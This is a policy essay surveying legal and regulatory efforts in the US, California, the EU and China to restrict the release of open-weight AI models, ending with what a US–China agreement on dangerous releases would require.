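Other lawyers disagree. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech because they are models of human expression. Courts would then usually require the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and to make it no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's answers are not really messages from one person to another, since they may express opinions that neither its user nor its developer holds. But it accepts that some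 laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. But restrictions on open weights can only work if they are imposed before publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

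One model for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court said that a censor must act quickly, take the matter to court and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill comes fairly close to this standard, since the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, but a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not come close.

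### Proposals to bar Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, some US officials threatened to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to MacCarthy in Tech Policy Press. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes trade and sanctions measures aimed at fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips rather than the model weights. By early December no general ban had followed, and Americans could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

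Sanctions on a developer don't necessarily affect what it publishes. In January 2025 the US put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to sell it controlled goods. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Several US states have barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, but these rules don't apply to private users.

A president who wanted to ban the models themselves would probably use emergency powers over foreign trade. The law that grants most of these powers forbids the president to use them against "informational materials", and in 2020 courts blocked an attempt to ban the video app TikTok partly for that reason. Congress has more freedom, and in 2024 it passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the government's concern that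 China could collect data on millions of Americans. That concern would be much weaker for a model that a bank runs on its own computers, because the model needn't send anything to China.

A safety rule would have a firmer basis. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a rule much like MacCarthy's, under which models could enter the American market only if they pass safety tests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also wants tests, followed by restrictions. CNAS (2026) cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference matters less for published weights than for hosted services, because anyone can remove the refusals from an American open model too.

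### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, a broader safety bill from 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* counts the bill among the proposals to limit open models.

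Legislators narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, so a company could have published weights without promising to switch off everyone else's copies. But it might still have been liable if someone fine-tuned the model cheaply and used it to cause a disaster, and Howard and other critics expected this to discourage publication. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it applied only to the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

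A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on their testing when they release a new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law treats open and closed models alike and gives the state no power to block a release. It may still help outsiders learn that a developer is about to publish something dangerous, if the developer describes the risk honestly.

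### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers open models and can stop some releases. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement, but they must still follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

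The exemption has two limits. The first is that the licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences impose extra conditions on large users. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement.

The second is "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The full duties then apply, even if the developer gives the weights away. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Kimi K2.5 would fall below this training threshold too. But the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, which makes the Act more flexible than the American export rule was.

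The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall of an open-weight model could only end official downloads in Europe. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 from Paris less than three months after these powers began, so the Act has not ended large open releases in Europe, though it may have led Mistral to test more carefully first.

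### China's position

The feasibility of a ban depends most on China, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese government could almost certainly stop them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see these models as an unacceptable risk.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Many observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. Nine days earlier, according to CNAS (2026), Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was barring public release. FDD's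 *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the discussions to concern about hacking and compares them to the American order of June.

Cheung and Wang think China is moving towards a tiered system. Companies could release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive ones would stay inside the country.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 entries, 23 of them about AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical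 infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) says models with at least two trillion weights could also face restrictions, but better sources don't confirm this figure. If it's right, the threshold would cover Kimi K3 and its successor.

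According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. Technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls, and companies exporting open-source technology would get simplified licences. The table compares this with American export law.

| What a developer does | United States | China's draft |
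|---|---|---|
| Sends private weights abroad | The Commerce Department can require a licence | Prohibited or subject to a licence, if the technology is listed |
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | Disputed; the June order tried to require a licence | Not covered |
| Publishes new weights | No licence needed | Apparently subject to a simplified licence, if the technology is listed |
| Leaves old weights online | Not covered | Not covered |

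The third row matters most. If the final rules require a licence, even a "simplified" one, before a listed model is first published, officials will have a routine chance to refuse its release. But a simplified process might also mean that they approve nearly everything. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

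The draft was open for public comment until 15 November, with final rules to follow. It didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open release so far, on 4 November. A company that expected stricter rules would also have had a reason to publish early.

China has several reasons to keep its models open. Webster writes that they earn goodwill abroad, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on expensive American services. He doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a crackdown, because the government already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese targets is a more likely trigger. Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since he wrote in August, and Chinese hospitals and power companies have old software too.

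### Chips and rented computing

The United States can't order Moonshot not to publish a model, but it can make the model harder to train. Since 2022 it has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. According to CNAS, Chinese developers have responded by smuggling chips, using data centres in other countries, and distilling American models.

Chinese companies could use foreign data centres largely because of the same legal question that complicated the Fable 5 order, which is whether remote use counts as an export. The chips stayed in a country such as Malaysia and the Chinese company only sent work to them, so no controlled product entered China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to address this, which took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that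 data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips. Because the rule controls the chips, which are physical goods, it does not have to treat remote use as an export.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. That would probably lengthen the capability lag. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, and the estimate assumes that it finds no other source of chips.

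Chip controls are a blunt way to prevent misuse, because they slow down a model for translating documents as much as one for breaking into networks. They also do nothing about weights that are already public, and they can make publication more attractive. A company that has too few chips to serve all its customers, as Moonshot did in July, can publish the weights and let other companies run the model for those customers. Webster sees China's shortage of computing power as a reason for its support of open weights, as do Cheung and Wang. Tighter controls might therefore lead to fewer Chinese models while giving developers more reason to publish each one.

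Measures against distillation are better targeted, since they address one specific way of copying dangerous skills. Providers can close fraudulent accounts without any new law. Governments can add penalties, but they have to prove who was behind the accounts, and the threatened ban on the resulting models would affect American users more than the developers in China.

### Which measures changed what people could download

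The record so far is thin, and most of the measures are too new or too weak to show much.

| Measure | Effect on published weights by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | None; it exempted them, and the government withdrew it |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None directly; both models were closed |
| US voluntary review, 2026 | No known delay to an open release |
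| California's SB 53 | More disclosure, but no power to block |
| EU AI Act | No known case of a blocked release |
| China's talks with developers and draft controls | Possibly some caution, but strong models still came out |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Government pressure may have influenced how two Chinese companies release their models. Z.ai attended the Commerce Ministry's talks before its staged release of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek introduced its separate approval for weights less than three weeks after the consultation on the draft closed. The companies' own worries about hacking, or their wish to earn more from hosted services, could also explain both decisions. Neither company has said publicly that the government told it to hold back.

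Governments have hardly tried to stop the publication of weights, so there is no record of such a ban failing. These results are good evidence that a government can quickly have a hosted model withdrawn, and that its rules for its own companies don't affect publication elsewhere.

### What an agreement with China would need

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. As the summit began, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention.

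Their stated worries overlap. China's Commerce Ministry says its draft controls are partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software by themselves, and the American order of June was also about hacking. Neither government would gain from a criminal gang that could attack hospitals in both countries. An agreement to act on this would need at least the following:

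1. **A shared limit.** Both sides would have to agree which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and test for them in the same way. CNAS (2026) warns that, without reliable measurements, a dangerous open model could pass a badly drawn line and spread around the world. The tests would have to cover altered versions of the model with good agent tooling.
2. **A decision before publication.** Each government would need the legal power to delay a release. China seems to have it already, while the United States would need a new law that could survive a free-speech challenge.
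3. **Security for the weights.** A model that both sides had agreed to withhold could still leak, so developers would need to protect it against thieves and careless employees.
4. **A way to handle disputes.** If one side thought the other had let a dangerous model out, it could use the incident channel to warn defenders and ask for an explanation.
5. **A review date.** A limit suited to 2027 might be pointless by 2029, when many others could build the same model or defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

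An agreement against publishing the weights of such models would be easier to check than one against building them. A company can train a model in secret, but if it publishes the weights, the other government can download and test the model the same day. The agreement would therefore need less inspection than arms control usually requires. A government could still cheat by arranging an anonymous leak, although testers could often tell which developer's model it was.

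The harder problem is that China would have more to give up. Open release helps its companies compete despite a shortage of chips, while the leading American developers already keep their best models closed and would lose little. China might ask for looser chip controls in return, which Amodei and many US officials would oppose because they fear a military rival more than they fear open models. China would lose less from a limit that affected only a few models for a year or so, and might accept a smaller concession.

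Other countries would matter too, because Mistral could publish a model that Moonshot and Amazon were barred from publishing. Japan and the United Arab Emirates also have ambitious developers. The EU can already restrict models with systemic risk, so it could join without a new law. Countries that depend on open models because they can't train their own would be more likely to cooperate if the agreement protected their access to models below the limit.
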